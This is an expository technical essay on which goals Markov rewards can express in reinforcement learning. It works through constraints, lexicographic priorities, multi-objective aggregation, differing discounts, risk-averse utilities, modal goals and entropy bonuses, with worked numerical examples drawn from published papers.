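In all the failures with buttons and grids, the agent's current state leaves out something Alice cares about, such as the first button or the direction of travel. Abel, Dabney and colleagues therefore propose, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, using the algorithms to check whether a state description is adequate for the task. But failures can have other causes. In the steady-state counterexample, the cause was that Alice distinguished between policies that never behave differently.

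### How often a random goal has a reward

To see whether inexpressible goals are rare, Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies. Except for whichever feature they were varying, the environments had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They drew 200 sets for every data point and tried both the strict and the lenient reading.

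The researchers varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed from one another. The paper plots the expressible share, which was below 100% in nearly all cases. It was higher on the lenient reading and fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew. The most striking decline came as the policies in a set became more different. The researchers caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

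An environment with four states and three actions has 81 policies. If every policy reaches every state, a pair of policies passes the check for the strict reading only if the two differ in exactly one state. Each policy has 8 such partners among the other 80, so 10% of pairs pass.

The experiment shows that inexpressible sets can be found without an elaborate construction, but not that 90% of people's goals are inexpressible. Nobody wants a robot to follow one of two randomly picked policies, and when people accept several policies, their reasons often apply state by state, such as "either lane is fine here". The decline with greater differences between policies is more informative about real goals, because "clockwise or anticlockwise" is also a choice between policies that differ almost everywhere.

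### Learning from a constructed reward

Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that their algorithm produces. They used Russell and Norvig's grid, which has four columns and three rows, and made the agent slip sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepts two policies. Under both, an agent on a square next to the fire never aims in a direction that could land it in the fire, and relies on slips to make progress.

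The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. It learned for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times. They compared the constructed reward with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. For each, they measured how closely the agent's preferred actions matched the nearest acceptable policy along the path it would take, with 1.0 for a perfect match.

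With the constructed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, it levelled off slightly below a perfect match. This confirms that the constructed reward works, but it doesn't show that the usual reward is worse, because the two rewards make different policies optimal and the experiment measured success by Alice's list. The researchers also point out that the agent learns faster with the constructed reward partly because Alice needed to know the transition probabilities and the acceptable policies to build it. With that knowledge, she could have given Bob one of the policies directly.

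### One reward for several environments

A constructed reward would be more useful if Alice could reuse it where she doesn't know the right policy. Abel and colleagues show how to look for a single reward that expresses the same task in several known environments with the same states and actions. They put the constraints from all the environments into one linear programme.

Their example of a goal without a shared reward again has two rooms, and the agent starts in either with equal probability. Alice wants action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In the first environment, action 1 means staying and action 2 means changing rooms, so an agent that does as she wants ends up in the first room and stays there. In the second environment, the effects are swapped, so the agent ends up in the second room and stays there. If the reward depends only on which room the agent is in, the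 first room must have the higher reward in the first environment and the lower reward in the second.

This proof relies on rewards that depend on the state alone. If Alice can also reward actions, giving 0 for the right action in each room and −1 for the wrong one works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts arise with rewards for actions, and one is easy to construct for policy orderings. Suppose Alice ranks policies by the number of rooms in which they press button 1, so that "1 then 2" ties with "2 then 1". Let X be the extra reward for pressing button 1 in the first room, and Y the extra reward in the second. With a discount of 0.9, the tie requires X = 0.9Y if the agent always reaches the second room, and X = 0.45Y if it reaches it only half the time. Both X and Y must be positive, so no reward fits both environments, and Alice would have to construct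 a new one whenever the chance of reaching the second room changed.

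## Goals with several objectives, constraints or absolute priorities

Most owners want several things at once. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi between an airport and a university, which should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. The reward can be a weighted sum of these three objectives if the owner would always trade a minute's delay for the same amount of energy, and has a similar fixed rate for safety. Difficulties arise when the owner has no fixed rates, and which axiom fails depends on how the owner combines the objectives.

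### Constraints on an average

Suppose the parcel robot's owner wants to earn as much as possible but has promised the city that, on average, the robot will stay within an emissions allowance. Each plan has two expected totals, the earnings and the unused emission credits, and the second must not be negative:

- A: (5, 0)
- B: (4, 1)
- C: (10, −1)

A and B both keep the promise and A earns more, so the owner prefers A to B. Now let a fair coin decide whether the robot follows C or the plan that the owner picks:

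- ½A + ½C: (7.5, −0.5)
- ½B + ½C: (7, 0)

Only the mixture with B satisfies the promise, so the owner's ranking reverses. The independence axiom rules out such a reversal, so no expected utility can represent the goal. No reward can represent it either, even one that depends on the whole history.

The same plans violate continuity. C breaks the promise, so it ranks last. A gamble between A and C also breaks the promise if C has any chance at all, which makes the gamble worse than B. If C has no chance, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. There is no break-even point in between. (The continuity example that Bowling and colleagues print doesn't work, because it treats as infeasible a history that must be feasible in their independence example.)

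Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses an example with two states to show how it differs from an ordinary one. In the left state, the agent can stay, for rewards of (0, 0), or move right, for (1, −1). In the right state it can only stay, for (1, 1). Only the first step counts, and the second expected total must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, and moves right from there with probability m, the totals are:

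- First: 0.2 + 0.8m
- Second: 0.2 − 0.8m

The best choice is m = 0.25, so the agent has to randomise. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6 instead, the best choice is m = 2/3. The best choice on the left therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start on the right. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

If the two rewards are added with a weight λ on the second, no value of λ makes the correct policy the only optimal one. Moving right is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy is optimal, including both the correct one and always moving, which violates the constraint. Szepesvári calls relying on such a sum the scalarization fallacy and compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even on average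 against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent adapts.

The comparison also suggests solving constrained problems by continually adjusting λ while the agent learns. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends both points to the wider class of goals given by a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. It shows that no fixed Markov reward expresses these goals, and recasts the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the costs. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but that methods for single rewards are still useful as components of methods for solving them.

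Some designers won't accept a robot that randomises, because its decisions are hard to explain or reproduce. Ruling out randomisation makes the problem computationally much harder. Szepesvári describes a proof by Eugene Feinberg that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof turns the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of N places exactly once into a constrained problem. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its starting place, and two constraints require its discounted return to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy has this return only if the agent comes back to its starting place every N steps, and so visits every other place exactly once in between.

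### The reply from sequential consistency

Bowling and colleagues reply that such goals violate sequential consistency, the condition that plans and later choices agree. Before the coin toss, the owner plans for the robot to follow B if the coin doesn't select C, because A would break the promise. If the coin then doesn't select C, the expected totals are those of A or B alone, so A keeps the promise and earns more. If the owner recalculates and switches to A, they abandon the plan although nothing has happened that it didn't allow for. If they stick to B, they give up earnings to compensate for emissions that never occurred. Bowling and colleagues accept that someone might reject independence, but think it much harder to reject sequential consistency.

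I find no reply to this for an owner with one robot and one coin toss.

 

The constraint makes more sense for a fleet. If a thousand robots each toss a coin, about 500 follow C and together overspend 500 credits, which the others can save by following B. But then the owner cares about the history of the whole fleet, in which total emissions either exceed the allowance or don't. A preference over lotteries of fleet histories can satisfy independence, for example if the city charges a fine for every credit overspent. The reward may still have to depend on total emissions.

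### Absolute priorities

Other owners refuse to sacrifice any amount of one objective for any gain in another. They might want the robot to avoid injuring pedestrians above all, and to take parcels into account only when two plans are equally safe. This goal violates continuity but can satisfy the other three vNM axioms.

To see why, take the earlier utilities of 1 for Fast, 0.8 for Slow and 0 for Lost, and suppose an injury has a utility of −P. The owner prefers a certain Slow to Fast with any chance ε of an injury, which requires

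0.8 > (1 − ε) − εP, or P > (0.2 − ε)/ε

P must exceed 199 if ε is one in a thousand, and 199,999 if ε is one in a million. No finite penalty is large enough for every ε.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner extended utility theory to preferences that need not satisfy continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his result, a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if expected utilities represent it, where each utility is a list of numbers. The lists are ranked lexicographically, by the first entry where they differ, as in alphabetical order. Adding a multiple of the first entry to the second leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a multiple of the second to the first can change it.

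Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues obtain exactly two from an axiom they call Safety First. It says that there is an unsafe outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. If continuity still holds among safe lotteries, and the owner isn't indifferent between all safe outcomes, then a safe outcome has the utility (0, u) and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). For the robot, this gives:

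- 1% chance of injury, otherwise Fast: (−0.01, 0.99)
- 1% chance of injury, otherwise Slow: (−0.01, 0.792)
- Certain Lost: (0, 0)

Losing the parcel for certain is best, because it is the only safe plan. The other two are equally dangerous, so the second entry determines their order.

Adding memorylessness, in its repaired form, turns these utilities into rewards. For a transition t that neither ends the task nor causes an injury, the recursive formulas are

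u₁(t·h) = u₁(h)

u₂(t·h) = (1 + u₁(h))r(t) + γ(t)u₂(h)

The factor 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the rest of the history is safe. It is needed because an unsafe history must have a second entry of 0, whatever the robot earned before the injury. Suppose t has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9, and what follows has a 10% chance of injury and is worth 5 if safe. The utility of what follows is then (−0.1, 4.5), and the second entry for the whole is 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.85. A direct calculation gives the same result, since a safe run is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and has a 90% chance, and 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85.

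We can write both formulas together as u(t·h) = (0, r(t)) + Γ(t)u(h), where the reward is now a pair and the discount Γ(t) is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (r(t), γ(t)). The zero in the matrix's top row keeps earnings from affecting safety. With more priorities, the general theorem gives longer lists and larger matrices, with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it, except that a transition that ends the task has a matrix of zeros. Earlier work usually assumed that each entry had its own discount and didn't affect the others.

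### Which properties of optimal policies survive

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, a lexicographic goal, like an ordinary reward, always has a policy that is best from every starting state, depends only on the present state and never randomises. In a constrained problem, some best policy for a given distribution of starting states depends only on the present state, but it may have to randomise and may not be best for other distributions. In Szepesvári's example, an owner who gave the second total absolute priority would want the agent to stay on the left, however likely it was to start there. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy and constrained ones don't.

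The theorem assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ(t) is below 1, but the safety matrix has a 1 in its top row, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the paper's main example. The conclusion still holds there if the discounts on earnings are below 1. We can first restrict the agent in each state to the actions that maximize its chance of staying safe, then choose among those actions by the second entry, which is an ordinary discounted problem.

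The case for continuity is that few people live by absolute priorities. Every trip carries some risk to pedestrians, so an owner who took Safety First literally would keep the robot at the depot. If the robot had to go out, the owner would accept any delay to reduce the chance of injury from 0.0100001 to 0.01. Earnings would matter only when options were exactly equally safe, which is rare when many small risks differ. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

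Still, an owner with absolute priorities is consistent. Their plans agree with their later choices, and an agent can pursue their goal without randomising. Strict priority is also reasonable when ties are common, as when many routes carry no risk. Shakerinava and colleagues compare ways of planning a path near an unsafe region. A fixed penalty for risk may lead to a short cut through the region, while strict priority, or a constraint that allows no risk, leads to the shortest path around it.

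### When several objectives reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate give a general test for whether a single reward can combine several objectives. The test applies to a rule that ranks all policies, including randomised ones, by their expected returns under several Markov rewards with a shared discount. A single Markov reward with the same discount can produce this ranking if and only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does.

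The proof relies on each return being a linear function of the discounted visit counts. Under the rule, policies with the same returns on all the objectives must tie, so the return under the single reward can depend on the counts only through the original returns. Since the visit counts of randomised policies fill a solid region, the single reward's return must be a weighted sum of the original returns, possibly plus a constant.

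Skalse and Abate apply the test to strict priorities, constraints, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising the lowest return. All of these fail it except in special cases, such as when one objective always has the lowest return. Suppose the robot serves two customers, and the owner ranks plans by the expected benefit to whichever customer does worse:

- W: (10, 2)
- X: (2, 10)
- Y: (5, 5)
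- Z: (4, 4)

W and X tie, so both customers must have the same weight, w. Y is better than W, so 10w > 12w and w must be negative. But Y is also better than Z, so 10w > 8w and w must be positive. No number is both negative and positive, so no weights work.

This owner violates independence, which requires a coin toss between the equally good plans W and X to be exactly as good as either. The toss has expected benefits of (6, 6), which the owner ranks above all four plans. One can defend the owner because the toss gives both customers a fair chance, or defend independence because one customer will end up with 2 however the coin lands, and the owner ranked both of those results last.

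The test resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining the preferences of a group. If every individual and the group satisfy the vNM axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Harsanyi's theorem covers every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. Skalse and Abate had to prove their result for only those lotteries that policies can produce in a given environment, where there may be infinitely many outcomes.

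Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is a strict test. An owner who compares only a few of the robot's policies may need only a reward that ranks those. Suppose that any two of them either have the same chance of injury or differ by at least 0.001, and that their expected earnings never differ by more than 10. Any penalty above 10,000 for an injury then ranks them by injury risk first and earnings second. But no penalty is large enough in general, because randomising between policies or moving the robot to another city can create smaller differences in risk.

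### Vector rewards with thresholds

Miura asks what an owner gains by using several rewards and accepting a policy if each return reaches a threshold. This can express the goal of pressing different buttons in the two rooms, which no single reward could. Let the first reward be 1 for each press of button 2, and let the second be −1. With γ = 0.9, the policies have these returns:

| Policy | First return | Second return |
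|---|---|---|
| 1 then 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 then 2 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 then 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 then 2 | 1.9 | −1.9 |

Thresholds of 0.5 and −1.5 accept the two policies in the middle and reject the others. Miura proves that suitable rewards and thresholds exist if and only if no unacceptable policy has visit counts that are a weighted average of the acceptable policies' counts. Deterministic policies meet this condition unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical counts, as in the steady-state counterexample. There may need to be as many rewards as unacceptable policies.

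The extra expressive power depends on ruling out randomised policies. An agent that tosses a coin in each room has returns of 0.95 and −0.95, so it meets both thresholds. But half the time, it presses the same button in both rooms. The thresholds restrict only how often the agent presses button 2 on average, whereas Alice wanted the second press to depend on the first.

### Objectives with different discounts

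A weighted sum can fail even if the owner has fixed weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives:

| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
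|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent recalculates the returns the next day, it gets the same table and plays again. It puts off work every day and so ends up following the worst of the four plans.

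The first day's preferences, held fixed, satisfy the vNM axioms but violate temporal γ-indifference. With nothing before them, "play once, then work" is worth 3.20 and "always work" is worth 3.00. After one day of play, the same two futures contribute 2.68 and 2.70 to the original total, so the ranking reverses, which cannot happen with a nonnegative discount.

Pitis proves that if there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no Markov method of combining individual preferences can meet all of these conditions: the individual and combined preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency; the combined preference is indifferent whenever all the individual ones are; every objective matters; and the method works for any individual preferences.

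By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value of two objectives is a weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the first plan's lead over the second from the next step on, under each objective. If the objectives have discounts γ₁ and γ₂, the combined lead at the present step is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. If the combined preference has a discount γ, this must equal γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). Choosing plans with D₂ = 0 gives γ = γ₁, and choosing plans with D₁ = 0 gives γ = γ₂. No single discount therefore works for work and play, because γ would have to be both 0.9 and 0.5.

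The argument doesn't show that anyone is irrational. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who have no reason to be equally patient. Imposing a common discount on both would avoid the conflict, but the robot would then no longer serve the preferences they actually have.

Pitis instead lets the weights depend on the past by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, so the agent starts work as planned. The reward is no longer Markov, but adding one number per objective to the state would restore the Markov property.

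Under this solution, the first day's preferences govern all later days. Pitis objects that the present generation shouldn't be bound by its ancestors' preferences, and proposes letting the weights drift back towards their current values. In a numerical example, the agent gradually comes to prefer playing once every ten steps. If past weights have no influence, the agent plays for five steps before settling into this routine, and the first day's value is 2.635. If they keep 90% of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then adopts the routine, for a value of 3.105. The first day's ideal plan is worth 3.2. The first decision maker therefore gives up a little value so that later ones can follow their own preferences, but the plan is no longer fully consistent over time.

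### Values that cannot be compared

All the owners so far could rank any two options, but some people can't, and their goals violate completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues give the example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which are hard to measure on the same scale. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that things are comparable only in some respect, so a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball but can't simply be greater.

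An owner who can't choose between two options may not be indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option tests this. Suppose the owner can't rank a faster delivery against better privacy for the customer. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the faster delivery once it was made another second faster, because an option that is better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If they still can't decide, they weren't indifferent. A reward gives each option a number, so it must either rank them or make them exactly equal.

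One defence of completeness is that the robot has to do something, and an owner with gaps in their preferences may allow a series of choices that leaves them worse off. They might let the robot exchange the slightly faster delivery for privacy, and then exchange privacy for the original, slower delivery. Neither exchange goes against a preference, but the result is worse than the starting point. The owner can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already given up, but the robot then has to remember the options given up.

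The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, partly because completeness requires so much of the person who holds the preferences. A utility function can still agree with every comparison made by someone with incomplete preferences, but it also ranks the pairs they left open. A designer who writes a reward for that person therefore makes some of their value judgements for them. Abel and colleagues recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't conclude that designers should stop using rewards.

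## Goals about risk, randomised choice and possible outcomes

An owner with one objective and complete preferences can still want something that no Markov reward expresses. They may care how much the total reward varies, what the robot could have done, or whether it chooses at random.

### A penalty for variance

Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses between a further reward of 0 and a further reward of 1. Its owner wants a high total on average but dislikes variation. They score each policy by the mean of the total minus a penalty multiplied by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the penalty is 4, the scores are:

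| Second reward chosen | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| The opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, and this stays true for any penalty above 2.

To try to reproduce this with a Markov reward, let x be the new reward for choosing 1 and y the new reward for choosing 0, with a discount of 0.9. The first step contributes the same amount under every policy. The second step contributes 0.9x if the agent always chooses 1, 0.9y if it always chooses 0, and 0.45x + 0.45y if it chooses the opposite. The third amount is the average of the other two, so it can't exceed both, and choosing the opposite is never the only best policy. Letting the discount depend on the first reward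 doesn't help, for the same reason as with the owner who wanted exactly one parcel.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and say that a richer state would fix it. They are right about the best policy, since an owner who wanted a total of exactly 1 would satisfy the vNM axioms and want the same behaviour. But the variance penalty also violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores 2, which beats a certain total of 1. If we mix each equally with a certain total of 1, the first becomes an equal chance of 1 or 2 and scores 0.5, while the second still scores 1. This reverses the ranking, so no expected utility can reproduce all of the variance-penalising owner's comparisons, even with a reward that depends on the whole history.

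The goal is also hard to defend, because an agent that has already received 1 turns down another 1 even though accepting it carries no risk. If the agent recalculated the scores at that point, neither choice would have any variance and it would take the 1, so the goal violates sequential consistency.

### Exponential utility as a Markov reward

Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the last. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. One common choice is exponential utility, 1 − exp(−αG), where G is the total reward and a larger positive α represents greater risk aversion. With α = 0.5, the certain reward has a utility of 0.918 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.498.

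If G is a plain sum without discounting, this utility fits the recursive formula. Let t have a reward of r, and let the history h after it have a total of G:

u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−α(r + G))

u(t·h) = (1 − exp(−αr)) + exp(−αr)u(h)

The new reward for t is therefore 1 − exp(−αr), and its discount is exp(−αr). With α = 0.5 and r = 2, the reward is 0.632 and the discount is 0.368. If t happens twice, the return is 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865, which equals 1 − exp(−2), the utility of a total original reward of 4. A transition with r = 0 gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 1.

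If no original reward is negative, every discount lies between 0 and 1, and the Markov Reward Theorem applies. An agent that maximises the expected return from the new rewards and discounts is then risk-averse about the original rewards. A negative reward produces a discount above 1, which is consistent with memorylessness but outside the range the theorem allows. For example, r = −1 gives a discount of 1.649.

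Exponential utility works because past rewards don't affect the owner's attitude to risk. If the robot has already earned 2, the utilities of the reliable 5 and the gamble become 0.970 and 0.815. The difference between them is 0.368 times its earlier size, but the owner still prefers the reliable 5. An owner who values a total at its square root prefers the reliable 5 when the robot has earned nothing, by 2.24 to 1.66, but prefers the gamble once it has earned 100, by 10.27 to 10.25. So this owner's robot needs a record of what it has earned.

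Few other objectives share this property. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study which objectives an agent can optimise by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. For undiscounted totals, they prove that the expected total and exponential utility are the only continuous objectives that can be optimised this way, apart from those that produce the same rankings as one of these two. They first show that any such objective must satisfy independence and must never reverse its ranking of two lotteries when the same amount is added to every outcome of both.

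Independence and continuity make the objective an expected utility. The second condition, which works like memorylessness, then implies that u(G + c) = a(c) + m(c)u(G) for every constant c. The utility is linear if m(c) is always 1 and exponential otherwise.

The goal of getting the highest median total violates independence. A plan with a 60% chance of 3 and a 40% chance of 0 has a median of 3, so an owner with this goal prefers it to a plan that yields 2 for certain. If both plans also have a 40% chance of breaking down and yielding nothing, the first plan's chance of 3 falls to 36% and its median falls to 0. The second plan's median is still 2, so the owner now prefers the second plan.

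Being able to calculate an objective step by step is not enough to optimise it. ENS Lyon's lecture notes *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explain that one can calculate the variance of a policy's total reward by tracking its mean and mean square. But the earlier variance example showed that the best action can depend on rewards already received.

An owner drawn to the variance penalty can reasonably use exponential utility instead. For small α, a lottery is then worth roughly the same to the owner as a guaranteed amount equal to its mean minus α/2 times its variance, an approximation that appears in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026). But exponential utility always increases with the total, so the agent never turns down a free reward of 1.

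### Skalse and Abate's theorem about risk

Skalse and Abate prove a theorem that seems to rule out this construction. If two Markov rewards share a fixed discount γ of at least 0.5 and their returns rank all infinite trajectories the same way, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other. So the second return cannot be an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the first.

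For example, suppose three transitions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and γ = 0.5. Repeating the middle transition forever gives a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1. Taking the best transition once and then the worst forever also gives a return of 1. The second reward must also give these two trajectories equal returns, so it must put the middle transition's reward halfway between the other two.

For other spacings, we can choose when the best transition occurs so that the trajectory ties with the middle one. If γ is at least 0.5, the discounted weights of those steps can add up to any number in the required range, much as binary digits can represent any fraction. The share of discounted time given to the best transition therefore fixes the spacing of the rewards, as the break-even probability fixed the spacing of utilities in the vNM theorem.

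Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ must be at least 0.5, but the theorem needs some lower limit on γ. With γ = 0.1, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 and the rewards 0, 1 and 3 both order trajectories by the first step at which they differ, yet neither set is an affine transformation of the other.

The theorem is compatible with the exponential construction because the two treat the discount differently. Skalse and Abate apply one fixed discount below 1 to both returns. The construction starts from an undiscounted total and introduces a discount that falls as the original reward rises. A designer whose software accepts only one fixed discount therefore can't use the construction.

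Skalse and Abate mention another exception. A reward can reproduce any transformation of the return if the environment is a tree, so that only one route leads to each state, and the original rewards are 0 once the agent reaches the end of a branch. But the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the reward may encourage different behaviour in other environments.

### Combining discounting with risk aversion

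A variable discount isn't enough if the owner applies exponential utility to a discounted return. The exponential then splits as

exp(−α(r + γG)) = exp(−αr)exp(−αγG)

The owner evaluates the future with a caution of αγ instead of α, so later choices are less cautious. Suppose the robot chooses between the reliable 5 and the gamble on 11 at every step, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. The gamble becomes better once the caution falls below about 0.033, so the best plan is to take the 5 for the first four steps and gamble from then on. A robot that restarted the calculation at each step would always take the 5.

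*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) presents a similar example by Jaquette, who proved in 1976 that, with finitely many states, the best policy for such a goal eventually stops changing. A Markov reward exists again if each transition records its step number k, counted from 0. The reward is 1 − exp(−αγᵏr), and the discount is exp(−αγᵏr).

Keeping α the same at every step instead gives a simpler recursion. But according to *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the resulting objective may rank policies differently from the exponential utility of the discounted return.

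Under risk aversion, a discount is also no longer equivalent to a chance of stopping. With a discount of 0.9, a machine that costs 0.2 per step has a certain return of −2. If there is instead no discount and the machine has a 10% chance of stopping after each step, the return is still −2 on average, but the machine may run for a long time and lose much more. An owner with α = 0.25 finds this as bad as a certain loss of 2.68. If α is above about 0.53, the owner finds it worse than any certain loss, however large.

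In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) use an example like this to argue against modelling random stopping as a discount when the owner is risk-averse. They study undiscounted tasks that eventually end and have both positive and negative rewards. They prove that if the best achievable exponential utility is finite, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and never randomises.

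### What the agent could have done

Other goals concern what is possible as well as what happens. A robot instructed to "always be able to return to the start" must stay in states from which it can return, but it doesn't have to go back. Skalse and Abate call goals of this kind modal. They define a modal reward R◇(s, a, τ), which depends on the state s, the action a and the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state. For example, the robot might get a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't reach the start.

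Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, the modal reward is an ordinary Markov reward, because τ is fixed. They also prove that no single ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous". They define a vacuous modal reward as one for which such an ordinary reward exists, so this second result is true by definition. Applying it to a particular goal requires showing that the goal isn't vacuous.

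A delivery through a gate is such a case. The owner values the delivery at 1 and entering a place from which the robot can't get back to the depot at −2. In one town the gate opens from both sides, while in another it locks behind the robot. Going through and delivering is worth 1 in the first town and −1 in the second, and staying outside is worth 0 in both. If the robot can't see the lock, its history is the same in both towns. No reward computed from that history, Markov or not, can rank going through above staying outside in one town and below it in the other.

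This goal does not fit the framework of Bowling and colleagues, in which the owner ranks histories without reference to an environment. It does fit if the robot's observations include whether the gate locks, because the two deliveries then produce different histories.

Skalse and Abate object that writing a separate reward for each environment requires listing every state from which the start is reachable, although the point of reinforcement learning is to act in unknown environments. This is less of a problem for a designer who can compute the list from a map or a simulator. But simulators are imperfect, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a robot trained to avoid risky states may cope better with simulator errors than one trained to avoid only unsafe states.

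They also sketch a way to learn some modal goals. The agent learns a second task alongside its main one, such as returning to the start, and the main reward depends on how well the agent could do at that second task. In one version, the designer multiplies the main reward by a number that is 0 if the start is out of reach. This works for positive rewards, but if the robot gets a negative reward at every step, multiplying by 0 removes it, so the robot has a reason to go somewhere it can't return from. Subtracting a penalty when the start is out of reach would avoid this.

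### Rewarding random choice

A Markov reward can't make a randomised policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player might want to play each move a third of the time. If a Markov reward makes that mixture optimal, it also makes each of the three moves optimal on its own.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms encourage randomness by adding a bonus for entropy. The entropy of a policy π in a given state is H(π) = −Σπ(a) ln π(a), summed over the actions. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if it chooses among three actions with equal probability. The agent receives H(π)/β in addition to its reward, so a smaller β makes randomness more valuable. If rock, paper and scissors all earn the same reward, the only optimal policy is to play each a third of the time. Subramani and colleagues prove that the family of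 objectives with such bonuses can express a task that several alternatives to Markov rewards can't, although each of those alternatives can express a task that this family can't.

The entropy bonus violates independence. If two actions are each worth 10, independence requires a coin toss between them to be worth 10 too. With β = 1, the bonus raises its value to 10.69.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, July 2026) proposes a way to reconcile the two. It separates chance, which the environment imposes on the agent, from choice, which the agent makes. Having a choice may be worth more than an imposed lottery with the same probabilities, because an agent that chooses can still adapt. Pitis therefore applies independence only to lotteries over plans that never randomise, so that all the uncertainty comes from outside the agent.

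Together with dynamic consistency, this gives the recursive formula from Pitis's earlier work, with a reward R(s, a) and a discount γ(s, a). Pitis assumes that the formula still applies when the next state is one in which the agent chooses at random. It remains to determine how the agent chooses from a menu of actions with values Q(a), and what the menu is worth. Pitis imposes four conditions, two of which are forms of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):

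- Policy IIA: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, and not on what else is on the menu.
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never makes the menu worth less.

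If there are at least three actions and the discounts stay below 1, these conditions hold if and only if there is a positive β such that

π(a) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × E[V(s′)]

where both sums run over all actions b. The first line is the softmax or Boltzmann policy. The other two make up the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the value of the best action in the ordinary equation with a smoothed version of it.

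With β = 1 and two actions worth 10 and 9, the formulas give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The menu is worth 10.31, the sum of an expected value of 9.73 and an entropy bonus of 0.58. Without the bonus, this policy would violate value monotonicity, because adding the action worth 9 would lower the menu's value from 10 to 9.73.

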